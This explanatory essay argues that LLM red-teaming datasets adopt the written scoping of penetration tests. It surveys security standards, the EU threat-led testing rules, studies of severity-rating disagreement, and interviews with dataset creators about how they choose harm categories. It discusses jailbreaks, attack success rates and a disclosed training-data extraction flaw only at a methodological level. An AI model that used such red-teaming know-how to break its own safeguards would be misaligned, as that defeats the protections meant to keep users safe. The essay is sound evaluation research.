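# Penetration-test scoping as a model for defining the scope of LLM red-teaming datasets

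## Penetration tests, red-teaming datasets and the proposal to link them

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system to find weaknesses that a real attacker could exploit. Before the test begins, the system's owner and the testers agree in writing on what the testers may attack, which kind of attacker they will imitate, which techniques they may use and when they will stop. People who test large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also attack them, by writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Some publish their prompts as a red-teaming dataset, which others can run against any model. Most of these datasets are made without a prior written agreement, and their makers largely decide for themselves which harms to cover.

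The proposal is that a red-teaming dataset, like a penetration test, should have a written scope, fixed before anyone collects prompts. The scope specifies the target (the exact system a result applies to, with its version and configuration) and the threat model (who might cause the harm, and with what aims, knowledge, access and resources). It also lists the attacks that prompt writers may use, defines each harm, and sets exit criteria, the conditions for finishing the collection or stopping it early. This is meant to make results depend less on who built the dataset and to let readers compare scores across datasets.

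### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

Security teams look for weaknesses in several ways that outsiders easily confuse. A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known weaknesses. On a company's payroll website, for example, it might detect an outdated component and list it without trying to exploit it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) notes that such scans have high false-positive rates. In a penetration test, a person tries to exploit the outdated component to find out whether it gives access to the payroll records and what else can be reached from there. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes security guidance for organisations, also distinguishes the two this way, by whether a weakness is only detected or also exploited.

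A cyber red-team exercise tests the whole company, not just its website. The team imitates a specific adversary, or a type of adversary, and may ignore the website and telephone an employee instead. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that such an exercise can include deception by email, by telephone or in person, and that it also examines how well the organisation defends itself.

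According to the same catalogue, penetration testing can determine how far a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints", such as time, resources and skills, and all parties agree on the rules of engagement before testing starts. Readers need to know the constraints and rules to interpret the result. If two testers without a password fail to get into the payroll site in a week, the company has learned something about outsiders with the same amount of time, but very little about a malicious employee with a valid login. The scope defines what the testers will and won't test, and the rules of engagement set out the agreed permissions and limits on how they test it. Professional standards describe how to write both.

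### From a prompt to a score

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University traces the term "red team" to Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Cybersecurity adopted the term, and AI developers then took it from cybersecurity. Cyber red-teamers break into systems, whereas people who red-team an LLM mostly type prompts. CSET reports that some experts consider LLM red-teaming closer to stress-testing software than to attacking a network.

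*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines AI red teaming as adversarially probing generative AI systems to uncover harms. People or programs can do the probing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that automated red teaming typically involves an attacking model, the target model, and a model that judges the target's answers.

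The judge has no real equivalent in a penetration test. A tester who opens a payroll record she has no right to see has plainly succeeded. With an LLM, a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or another language model has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful. Participants at a workshop that CSET (2025) held on AI testing acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming, and CSET lists what it means to "break" a model as an open question.

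A harmless example shows where the decisions occur. Suppose a team building a dataset starts from a harm taxonomy, a list of defined categories of harmful output. The team defines one category, "demeaning content", as text that humiliates an identifiable person. A writer on the team writes this prompt for it: "Write a rude poem about my neighbour Dave's garden gnomes." A model responds with seven lines about the gnomes and one about Dave's taste. The judge gives the poem a three. On the ten-point scale that Feffer and colleagues used, a score of six or more counts as a successful attack, so this attack has failed.

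The team repeats this for all 100 prompts in the dataset, and 12 answers reach six or more. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the judge finds that the model produced the harmful behaviour:

ASR = successful test cases ÷ all test cases = 12 ÷ 100 = 12%.

If the team had defined demeaning content as text that *insults* an identifiable person, the line about Dave's taste might well have counted, and the ASR would have been 13% without any change to the model or the poem. One poem makes little difference, but the definition applies to every prompt in its category. Someone also had to decide that rude poems belonged in the dataset.

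Such decisions vary widely in practice. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Some instructions didn't define what counts as harmful, while others included whole taxonomies with criteria for each category. To measure how instructions affect the score, the researchers took five real instruction texts from past exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One attacking model turned each of the 45 versions into 100 prompts, refined them, and tried them on five target models. A typical shift in the kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical shift in the target model.

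Three kinds of harm and five targets are a small sample for estimating such factors, and a single language model judged all the answers. Still, if the choice of harm affects the result nearly as much as the choice of model, a bare ASR can't be attributed to the model alone. Feffer and colleagues go further and call an ASR uninterpretable if it is reported without the instructions behind it.

### The case for rules of engagement

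*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for borrowing from cybersecurity. This position paper argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its practices. Part of its evidence is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, taken from an earlier technical report by largely the same team. The comparison records which stages of an engagement the papers mention. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or a pre-engagement stage, in which a red team and its host organisation agree on what they are about to do.

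The count of zero out of 99 is striking, but it covers only what authors wrote down. The stages also use cybersecurity terms, so a research group that chose a harm taxonomy before writing its first prompt has done some of the work of pre-engagement, even if it used another name. The later review by Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red-teamers frequently include rules of engagement listing what not to do. The comparison is good evidence that AI researchers seldom document an agreed starting point, but weaker evidence that they never have one.

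Sinha and colleagues use "rules of engagement" broadly, to include the scope and the threat model. They start from the fact that a red team and its host depend on each other. The host has to say what it wants to learn and which adversary it fears, and the team has to stay within those bounds and report what it finds. Formal rules that both sides agree on beforehand protect the host from accidental damage and the testers from legal trouble, and set when the testers may publish. The rules also shape the findings, because they determine which risks come first and which skills and tools the team brings.

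According to the paper, much of this is missing in AI. The usage policies of leading providers often don't protect good-faith security research. Work on jailbreaks (attempts to make a model violate its own safety policies) has been criticised for leaving the threat model implicit and for chasing small gains in ASR instead of asking what harm would follow. Sinha and colleagues also cite a case of poor coordination in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. That case supports better disclosure more than better scoping. They argue from the long experience of cybersecurity and by analogy, and offer no trial in which teams with formal rules did better than teams without them.

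Sinha and colleagues contrast their own position with an argument against the analogy, which holds that software and AI differ in kind, that each should have its own form of red teaming, and that applying cybersecurity's structure to AI would be wrong at a time of rapid change. Some who hold this view want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding them. A vendor's article on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls retrofitting existing security teams for AI risks inadequate and potentially dangerous. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* makes the milder claim that prompt-based and cyber red teaming assess different things, so neither can replace the other.

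Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care about the distinction. They take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it, and a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. This argument is persuasive for a deployed product, but less so for a collection of prompts, which tests a model's answers and not the surrounding software. A better defence of borrowing from penetration testing, at least for datasets, is that one can adopt the habit of agreeing on terms in advance without believing that offensive text and data theft are the same kind of problem.

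Others have argued for related ideas. *AI Red Teaming*, a post from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places AI red teaming within the established framework for testing software. CSET calls red teaming highly subjective and recommends standardising it, or at least clarifying what an exercise is supposed to measure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) objects that current efforts focus on flaws in individual models and overlook the wider systems around them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which predates the position paper, proposed a bank of basic questions to settle before an exercise. Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari co-wrote that paper, the position paper and the 2026 study of instructions, which partly explains why the three agree.

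### From an exercise to a dataset

Sinha and colleagues' recommendations concern exercises against a system. Such an exercise has a host, targets a particular version of a particular product, and ends at some point. Asking for a written scope for a *dataset* goes a step further, and the argument for scoping exercises does not automatically apply there.

The main obstacle is that published datasets are reused. Other people run the prompts on models that the dataset's makers never saw, perhaps with another judge and other settings. The makers can therefore at most describe the kind of system they had in mind, whereas a penetration tester can specify the exact system under test. They also usually have no host, so the clauses about accidental damage and legal protection lose much of their purpose, and there is nobody to object that an important harm is missing. Using a published dataset somewhat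 resembles running a vulnerability scan, in which a program works through a list of weak points compiled in advance. The comparison with penetration testing holds, if at all, for the building of the dataset, when people are still deciding what to attack and how.

The argument for a written scope then runs as follows.

1. Written scoping makes penetration tests interpretable. A reader of the results can tell which system, which attacker and which limits they refer to.
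2. Red-teaming datasets lack such a document.
3. The elements of a penetration test's scope have counterparts in a dataset, in spite of reuse and the missing host.
4. Writing these elements down before collection reduces the reliance on individual judgement.
5. Results from different datasets then become comparable.

The first premise is better supported than the second. Agreeing on terms beforehand is established practice in penetration testing, but the literature comparison behind the second premise covered papers on red teaming in general, without singling out datasets. Interviews with people who build datasets are more direct evidence.

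The last two premises are the most ambitious, and each could be false even if all the premises before it are true. A written definition may only move judgement earlier. Someone still has to choose between "humiliates" and "insults", and the judge still has to decide whether one line about Dave's taste does either. Comparable results also require more than documentation. Two teams could each write an exemplary scope, one for bored teenagers typing into a public chatbot and the other for a patient fraudster with paid access, and their success rates would still measure different things. A reader would at least know why the numbers differ, which an ASR alone does not show, but would be no closer to knowing which of two models is safer.

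## How a penetration test is scoped before it begins

The argument for a written scope rests on the claim that scoping makes penetration tests interpretable, so what clients and testers write down matters. Two guides describe scoping in detail. One is NIST Special Publication 800-115, a technical guide by Scarfone and colleagues that includes a template for the scope document. It dates from 2008 but remains in use, and GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government template for ordering penetration tests, lists it. The other is *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the preparation chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which working testers wrote from experience.

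The two guides use the term "rules of engagement" differently. PTES separates the scope (what is tested) from the rules of engagement (how it is tested), and recommends a separate meeting for each because people who discuss both at once get confused. Scarfone and colleagues put everything, including the scope, into one document called the rules of engagement. That document also authorises actions that the client's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into its systems.

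The PTES distinction is worth keeping because two tests can have the same scope but very different rules. Suppose two teams test a hospital's patient portal, but only one is allowed to phone the help desk and pretend to be a patient. If only that team gets in, the rules may explain the difference, rather than the testers' skill or the portal's quality.

### Goals, targets and owners

Preparation begins by asking why the client wants a test and whether it is required for compliance, which are the first two questions on the PTES questionnaire for network tests. Clients often don't know exactly what they need tested, so the tester has to guide them. Every test should have a goal that relates to serious damage to the organisation, and PTES doesn't count finding unpatched software as such a goal. The hospital might want to know whether someone can read another patient's test results. PTES recommends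 that clients whose security is still rudimentary start with a vulnerability analysis, which may be more useful to them.

The goal also affects how deeply the testers probe. They may concentrate on a single application or look for any way in across a wide range of internet addresses. PTES gives the example of a client who offers $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. If the same client wanted a test of one business-critical application for $1,000, the price per address would be the same, but the tester would have far more work and a reason to cut corners. Two teams can therefore both report that they tested an application when one had a day and the other had two weeks, so a reader needs to know the hours spent as well as the target.

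Next, the targets are listed. Scarfone and colleagues recommend listing the internet addresses of the systems that testers may attack. They also recommend a separate list of systems that testers must leave alone, preferably identified by name as well as address, such as a payroll database that the client considers too important to risk. Before testing starts, the testers check that the client owns everything on the first list, which they can do using public registration records. PTES warns of the legal consequences of breaking into a machine and later finding out that it belongs to someone else, such as a hospital or a government agency.

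Ownership is often divided. The hospital may own the portal's software but rent the servers from a cloud company, which may keep several customers' data on the same disks. The hospital can't consent on the cloud company's behalf, so the testers need that company's permission too. Some cloud companies have their own procedures for requesting it. The testers also have to find out which countries the servers are in, because the laws differ. Under PTES, each tester is personally responsible for checking this, because the tester will have to answer for any violation.

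The client and the testers then decide which attacker to imitate. In an outsider scenario, as Scarfone and colleagues describe it, the testers receive only the target addresses and gather everything else from public sources. In an insider scenario, they start inside the network with some access, usually that of an ordinary employee, and try to extend it. Clients who want both normally begin with the outsider scenario, because testers who have seen the network from inside know things an outsider wouldn't. The scenarios should cover the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including those by a malicious administrator. A patient portal adds a case between outsider and insider, the patient with a valid account.

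Another choice is whether to tell the client's IT staff about the test. An unannounced test shows how they react to an unexpected attack. But it costs more and takes longer, because the testers have to work slowly to stay unnoticed, and it misses many weaknesses that an announced test would find.

### Permissions and limits

Scarfone and colleagues want the list of forbidden activities to be explicit enough that nobody has to interpret it. If a question still comes up, the testers meet the client's contact person to settle it.

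Some techniques need separate approval. One is social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access. Criminals succeed with lures such as pornography and free gadgets, which an employer may not want in its staff's inboxes, so PTES advises testers to get written approval for every pretext. Another is denial of service, in which testers overload a system to see whether it stops responding. PTES recommends doing this on an identical copy that nobody depends on. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest using copies for risky tests, but warn that copies usually differ somewhat from the original, so tests on them can miss weaknesses in the real system.

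The client may restrict testing to evenings or weekends. For emergencies, PTES recommends a contact list with all the testers and their manager, two technical people at the client, two at each target organisation, and one senior manager at the client. Each contact should, if possible, be reachable at any hour in two ways. The parties also need to agree on what happens if the testers cause an incident or come across a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues ask whether testing should stop then and, if so, who can allow it to resume.

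Testers who succeed may gain access to data they should not see. US law protects personal health information, for example, and PTES advises testers to prove that they could have reached such data without opening or downloading it. A screenshot of the database's structure and file permissions can be enough. The testers' own notes are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them to repeat the break-in. Scarfone and colleagues therefore call for written rules on how testers store, send and eventually destroy everything they collect.

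Once a test is under way, satisfied clients tend to ask for more work. PTES warns that this "scope creep" can leave testers working for nothing and creates legal risk, because a casual request leaves no record of who agreed to what. It calls for a new statement of work that both sides sign before the extra work begins. Scarfone and colleagues similarly require testers to get specific permission for any departure from the plan, normally in writing, from the person who signed the original plan or whoever is in charge.

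The last step before testing is to sign off on the scope. In the template by Scarfone and colleagues, at least the test team leader and the client's senior management sign to confirm that they understand the scope and its boundaries. The PTES equivalent is the permission to test, which states the scope, warns that testing can crash systems, and frees the testers from liability if that happens. Testing should not start without it.

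### How a test ends

The term "exit criteria" does not appear in the PTES chapter or in the planning chapter and template by Scarfone and colleagues, but both guides cover the end of a test under other names.

The simplest way to end a test is to set an end date. PTES requires explicit start and end dates, and it recommends a deadline for retesting any weaknesses the client has repaired. A test can also end when the testers reach a goal. Scarfone and colleagues note that unannounced tests usually have such a boundary, for instance a certain level of access. Testers can also stop just before an action that would cause damage, once they have shown that an attacker could take it. The template also asks for "criteria for halting" the test, but these appear in its section on incidents and cover interruptions rather than completion.

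What a test's result means depends on how the test ended. Testers who stopped on a set date might have found more with another week, while those who stopped on reaching a goal have shown one way in and may never have looked for others. Neither guide gives a criterion for when testers have searched enough, and in practice the budget probably determines when they stop.

### An agreement for a patient portal

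The hospital's agreement might look like this. The details are invented.

| Part | Item | What the hospital and the testers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Goal | Find out whether anyone can read or change another patient's record through the portal |
| | Target | Patient portal, release 4.2, at the two internet addresses in the annex |
| | Exclusions | Ward systems, medical devices, and the payment page, which an outside firm runs |
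| | Owners | The hospital owns the software. The cloud company that hosts it has given written permission |
| | Attackers | Week 1: an outsider without an account. Week 2: a patient with one valid account |
| | Dates | 9 to 20 March, 80 hours of work in total |
| Rules of engagement | Allowed | Attempts to get past the login and past the checks on who may see which record |
| | Only on the test copy | Overloading the portal; changing or deleting records |
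| | Not allowed | Deceiving staff or patients |
| | Time of day | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| | Patient data | Testers prove access with the records of three fictitious patients. If a real record appears, they close it, save nothing and tell the hospital. They destroy their notes 30 days after the final report |
| | End | 20 March, or earlier if both attackers have reached a fictitious patient's record. Testers abandon any step that would alter a real record |
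| | Pause | If the portal slows down or a real intruder appears. Only the hospital's head of IT security can restart the test |
| | Contacts | Two testers, two hospital technicians and the cloud company's duty engineer, day and night |
| | Changes | Only in writing, with both signatures |
| | Signatures | The hospital's chief information officer and the leader of the test team |

In the first week, the testers try to get in without an account and fail. In the second week, one of them logs in as a patient and opens the record of a fictitious patient. She also notices that the link from the portal to the payment page seems to reveal more than it should. A criminal would follow it, but she can't because the payment page is out of scope. She reports the link, and the hospital writes to the payment firm for permission. The firm replies three weeks later, after the test has ended.

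In the final report, the testers can state that a patient with a valid account could read another patient's record in release 4.2, that they failed to do so without an account in five nights, and that nobody tested the payment page. A reader won't learn whether the hospital's staff would give away a password on the telephone, but can see from the agreement that the testers didn't try to get one that way.

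### Scenarios from threat intelligence

The hospital and its testers chose the two attackers from their own idea of who might be interested in the portal. Large financial firms in the EU have to base that choice on intelligence about real attackers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for these tests, which it calls threat-led penetration testing. The rules cover the most important banks, for example, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the responsible authority finds that a test isn't justified. Despite the name, these tests resemble red-team exercises more than ordinary penetration tests, because they are covert, take place on live systems, and cover a firm's people and processes as well as its technology.

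A test begins when the authority notifies the firm. Within six months, the firm has to submit a scope specification document approved by its management body. The document lists all the firm's critical or important functions, which for a bank might include processing payments. The firm has to explain why it included each function in the test or left it out. For each function it includes, it also names the computer systems behind the function, any outside provider that runs them, and the countries in which they operate. It also describes preliminary "flags", the objectives that the testers will try to reach, and states whether each one concerns the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of the system. The authority then has to approve the document.

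An outside provider only then gathers intelligence on who might attack this particular firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The provider proposes scenarios, and the firm's test lead selects at least three. At most one may be based on an imagined future threat rather than intelligence about existing threats. The intelligence is used to choose the attackers, but by then the firm has largely settled which functions they will attack.

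The testers turn the scenarios into a plan that describes, for each one, the simulated attacker, the attacker's motives and goals, the target systems, the flags and the expected route. The plan also lists the techniques that they may and may not use. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, and they have to mention it in their report. This makes the results much easier to interpret, because a reader can tell whether the testers got into the payment system by themselves or with the firm's help.

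The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks and ends when the firm's control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority's test managers agree to end it. The European Commission prescribes no other general condition for finishing. The firm can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, for example if it threatens to disrupt a critical service. Any change to the scope, the flags or the timeline needs the approval of both the firm's test leader and the authority's test managers.

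### The same scope in different hands

The hospital's report is interpretable in the sense of the first premise. But different testers working within the limits of the same agreement may find very different things.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) hired ten security professionals to test the live network of a university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. All ten received the same scope and standard instructions, and an account with student-level access. Each received a flat fee of $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

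Together, the ten participants found 49 distinct weaknesses that the researchers confirmed. Each participant found between 3 and 13, so if the university had hired only one of them, it would have learned of between 6% and 27% of what the group found. Most participants found the same two weaknesses, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

With only ten people and such a large network, the study can't show how much of this was skill. Ten hours is very little time for 8,000 machines, and people who start in different parts of the network will find different things. Their findings would probably overlap more on a single patient portal. One participant had also done a good deal of research on the network before the official start. However, every participant found at least one critical weakness that gave system-level or administrator-level access, so a narrow goal such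 as "can an attacker take over a machine?" may give more consistent results than a request for a list of weaknesses.

Even ranking the ten testers required a judgement about what makes a good test. Lin and colleagues call the assessment of penetration tests "inherently subjective". They scored each finding for technical difficulty and severity, then added the two scores. They deliberately rewarded difficult exploits, although ordinary penetration tests favour easy ones. The winner scored 111.4 points in total but had only the third-highest severity score. On severity alone, a tester with a total of 85.8 would have come first.

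The variation also remains when software replaces people. The study's main purpose was to compare the professionals with AI agents on the same network. Two configurations of one agent, running on different language models from 2025, each submitted 11 findings, of which 82% were valid for one and 55% for the other.

To ensure a minimum of skill, the European Commission requires an external test team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. A firm can make exceptions if it takes and records measures against the added risk. These requirements keep out beginners but may do little to reduce differences in skill among experienced testers.

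### Disagreement over severity

After testers find a weakness, many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate how serious it is. An evaluator makes eight choices about the weakness, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network or needs local access, and a formula turns the choices into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. Different evaluators are supposed to reach the same score.

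Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, an online survey of 196 people who use CVSS in their work. They divided eight real weaknesses and security deficiencies into two groups of four, and each participant rated one group from written descriptions. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% classified the attack as coming over the network and 30% as local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network. The official examples support the majority in both cases, but the minority's answers are understandable because either attack can involve a harmful file that arrives over the internet and then takes effect on the victim's computer.

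Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them gave severity ratings that differed from their earlier ones. The disagreement therefore doesn't come only from differences between people or their organisations.

Wunder and colleagues selected rating choices and weaknesses that experts already considered troublesome, so their figures probably overstate the disagreement over a typical finding. They also summarise an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which participants used an older version of CVSS to rate three fixed weaknesses and seven random ones. In that study, 38% of the evaluations still differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. A tester who has just exploited a weakness also knows more about it than someone who reads a short description, which may help when rating it.

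Wunder and colleagues found that correct answers depended more on properties of CVSS, such as its ambiguous categories, than on the evaluators' experience or their knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of them had never read. This suggests that better training alone wouldn't make scoring consistent. CVSS already comes with a specification, a user guide and a collection of worked examples, so written definitions of harm may not settle disputes by themselves either. Although 85% of the users considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

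### Narrow scopes and unrestricted attackers

The scope can also be misleading. A client who mainly needs to pass an audit has a reason to include only the systems that will do well. PTES advises against making compliance the primary goal of a test, because an organisation can meet every requirement and still be insecure. In the hospital's case, the payment page was out of scope because another firm runs it. That is a legitimate reason, but a hospital that suspected a problem with the page could have written the same exclusion.

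In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people in the UK who provide, buy or oversee penetration tests. They found the main problems in what comes before and after the attacks, rather than in the attacks themselves, and concluded that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services. The term "penetration test" was itself unclear, since people disagreed about how much manual work a scan needs to count as one. Lancaster University, where two of the three researchers worked, reported that some providers were frustrated with competitors who sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests.

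These 2016 interviews show that the preparation often goes wrong, but not how often clients narrow a scope on purpose. A written scope shows its readers what the test leaves out, and the EU also requires a justification for each omission. Neither helps people who never see the document. If the hospital tells its patients only that the portal "passed a penetration test", they won't learn that the test excluded the payment page.

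Even a scope set in good faith leaves out things that a real attacker would use. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that tests often have a narrow scope because time is short, while attackers can take as long as they like and use any technique. The hospital's testers worked for ten nights, left the staff alone and stopped at the link to the payment page. An attacker could spend a year on the portal and begin by telephoning the staff. The agreement records these limits, but the hospital can't learn from it how much safer they make the portal look.

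### Interpretable but not comparable

The professionals whom Lin and colleagues hired each found between 3 and 13 weaknesses on the same network. If two hospitals signed identical agreements and one report listed 3 weaknesses while the other listed 13, the difference could therefore come from the testers, and the counts alone wouldn't show which hospital's portal is safer. Counting only critical weaknesses wouldn't solve this, because two evaluators might disagree about which ones are critical. A fair comparison would require the same team to test both portals, or preferably several teams to test each, and the same people to rate all the findings.

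A standard report format would help a little. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), written for a scheme that tests financial firms, aims to make reports more uniform. Readers can then find the same kind of information in each report, but one team may still have tested more thoroughly than another that filled in the same form.

The claim that scoping makes tests interpretable is more modest and more defensible, at least for successful attacks. If a tester with an ordinary patient account opened another patient's record in release 4.2, then a patient could have done the same, however skilled or lucky the tester was. A failed attack shows much less, because another tester might succeed within the same limits. The first premise is therefore sound if it means that a written scope lets readers tell what a result refers to, but the scope does not let them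 rank two systems by their results.

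## How creators of red-teaming datasets decide which harms count

The second premise in the argument for a written scope is that red-teaming datasets lack one. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with these datasets about how they build a dataset, where their categories of harm come from, and how they judge a model's answers.

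### The 22 practitioners

To find interviewees, the researchers searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and on Papers with Code, which linked research papers to their software. After removing duplicates and unsuitable projects, they ranked the remaining 107 candidates by downloads, citations and similar signs of popularity. They invited 76, starting at the top, and 22 accepted. The researchers classed twelve as dataset creators and ten as reusers. The division isn't strict, since at least two of the creators had taken prompts from well-known older datasets.

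All 22 interview participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The others included an undergraduate and a high-school student. Six had worked on red teaming LLMs for about two years, seven for one year, and many of the rest for only a few months. Most would have had too little experience to join an external team under the EU's rules for threat-led tests, as would almost anyone in the field, which one participant dated to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The same participant said the field was about a year and a half old, which suggests that some of the interviews describe practice around 2024.

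The study is much more informative about universities than about companies. Sixteen of the 76 invitations went to people in industry, and only three of those people accepted. A company may well write down a scope before it tests its own model, but outsiders wouldn't know. The researchers also excluded projects on security exploits and code generation, whose creators are probably the most likely to know how penetration testers work.

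The evidence is also self-reported, although the researchers read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions before the interviews to make idealised answers less likely. They don't report how many participants had a written plan before collecting their first prompt, so the interviews are good evidence of how people choose harms, but not of how often they write the choice down beforehand.

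### A search with no boundary

Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search through endlessly many possible prompts for the ones that make a model fail. One called this "a very hard exploration problem". People who see it this way want a high attack success rate and prompts that are as wide-ranging as possible and differ by more than a few words.

The other two participants saw the task as a classification problem. One looked for hate speech in conversations with a chatbot, and the other looked for answers in which a model contradicts itself. They started with labels that defined what counted as a failure, then measured how well the results matched those labels. The researchers drew this distinction between approaches themselves, and it is imperfect because the participant who studied hate speech placed the work between the two.

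A penetration tester searches too, but within limits set by the client. In an unbounded search, every new kind of harmful answer is a gain, so there is never a reason to declare a harm out of scope. The searcher can also put off defining "harmful" until it's time to count the successes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend narrowing the search with scenarios that specify who is using the system, for what, and in what kind of conversation. Such scenarios are close to a written scope, though their recommendation comes from research on how people use computers rather than from security.

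Nineteen participants worked only with single-turn prompts, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer. This choice also determines which harms count, even if nobody intends it to. For example, a single-turn dataset can't capture the harm a chatbot does over many messages when it keeps flirting with a teenager who has asked it to stop.

None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. The participants were aware of this gap. One remarked that only a professional can tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate, and suggested working with social scientists as well. A hospital that hires penetration testers knows its patients and which of their records are most sensitive. Most participants had no partner with this kind of knowledge, and they tended to assess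 risks for people in general rather than for specific groups such as children or the elderly.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues specialise in human–computer interaction and recommend that researchers in that field be more involved. One can discount their recommendations a little for that reason, but the counts of 19 and zero don't depend on their specialism.

### Inherited, imported and personal definitions

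The participants built their datasets by reusing existing prompts, starting from scratch, or collecting real conversations between people and models. Those who reused prompts sometimes had little choice, because few datasets existed when they began. Others picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made their results easier to compare with published ones.

Participants who took prompts from existing datasets also adopted those datasets' definitions of harm. Two sampled instructions from AdvBench, a widely used collection from 2023, and another used BeaverTails, from the same year, with its 14 categories of harm. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, participants rarely questioned such definitions once they had adopted them. They complained mostly about repetition. The BeaverTails user said that most of its harmful requests were rewordings of one another, and an AdvBench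 user said much the same.

Dataset creators also adopt definitions of harm from the software they use. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags harmful text, to search a large set of conversations, then kept only the prompts whose answers Llama Guard, a similar classifier from Meta, had labelled as unsafe. The definitions of two companies that had no part in the project thus determined what went into the dataset. Another participant relied on a classifier trained on an older collection of offensive conversations, and acknowledged that the work had "inherited" its definition of toxicity.

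Some choices were personal. One participant mostly chose requests for illegal advice because they seemed the most important and straightforward, and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a 2024 dataset, because their labels didn't fit his understanding of copyright violation. This was presumably the entire category, since HarmBench has exactly 100 copyright prompts. A third, who was building a dataset about stigma, asked people for examples and read papers on the subject. The team then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US.

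None of these choices is absurd, since penetration testers' clients also rank harms. A researcher who leaves out copyright has done roughly what the hospital did when it excluded its payment page. But the hospital and its testers signed a document recording the exclusion, and the hospital will suffer if the exclusion was a mistake. A researcher doesn't have to justify dropping a category until the paper reaches reviewers, and perhaps not even then.

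### Categories before or after the data

People who collected real conversations still had to sort them into categories. One participant, who organised sessions to test how well models handle Spanish and Basque, fixed 22 categories of risk before the first session. Another noticed an online community whose members discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot. That participant's team collected the discussions first, then grouped what they found into six types of risk.

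If the team fixes the categories in advance, it can make sure it tests each one, and readers can see where it found nothing. But people tend to find what they are looking for, so if a chatbot does something harmful that fits none of the 22 categories, the testers may not record it.

Categories drawn from the data can capture unexpected harms, but they depend more on the person doing the sorting. Someone else might divide the same conversations into a different number of types. The categories also cover only what people happened to try. If nobody asked the chatbot for medical advice, there will be no category for bad medical advice, and a reader won't notice that it's missing.

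A published taxonomy doesn't remove this problem. One participant considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a well-known taxonomy of language-model risks, but that follows only if the taxonomy is complete. Another, who ran competitions in which people attacked models, thought such data could never be representative because new attacks and risks keep appearing.

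A written scope that fixes harm definitions before data collection would fit the first approach better. The 22 categories are closer to such a scope than any other practice in the study.

### From crowdworkers' topics to 14 categories

Published papers show in more detail how such choices were made for the datasets that others now reuse. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four of these datasets in a table, but several entries don't match the datasets' own papers. For example, the table lists about 2,400 test cases for HarmBench, while the HarmBench paper reports 510 behaviours. It also says BeaverTails draws on jailbreak prompts for OpenAI's models, while the BeaverTails paper names data from Anthropic.

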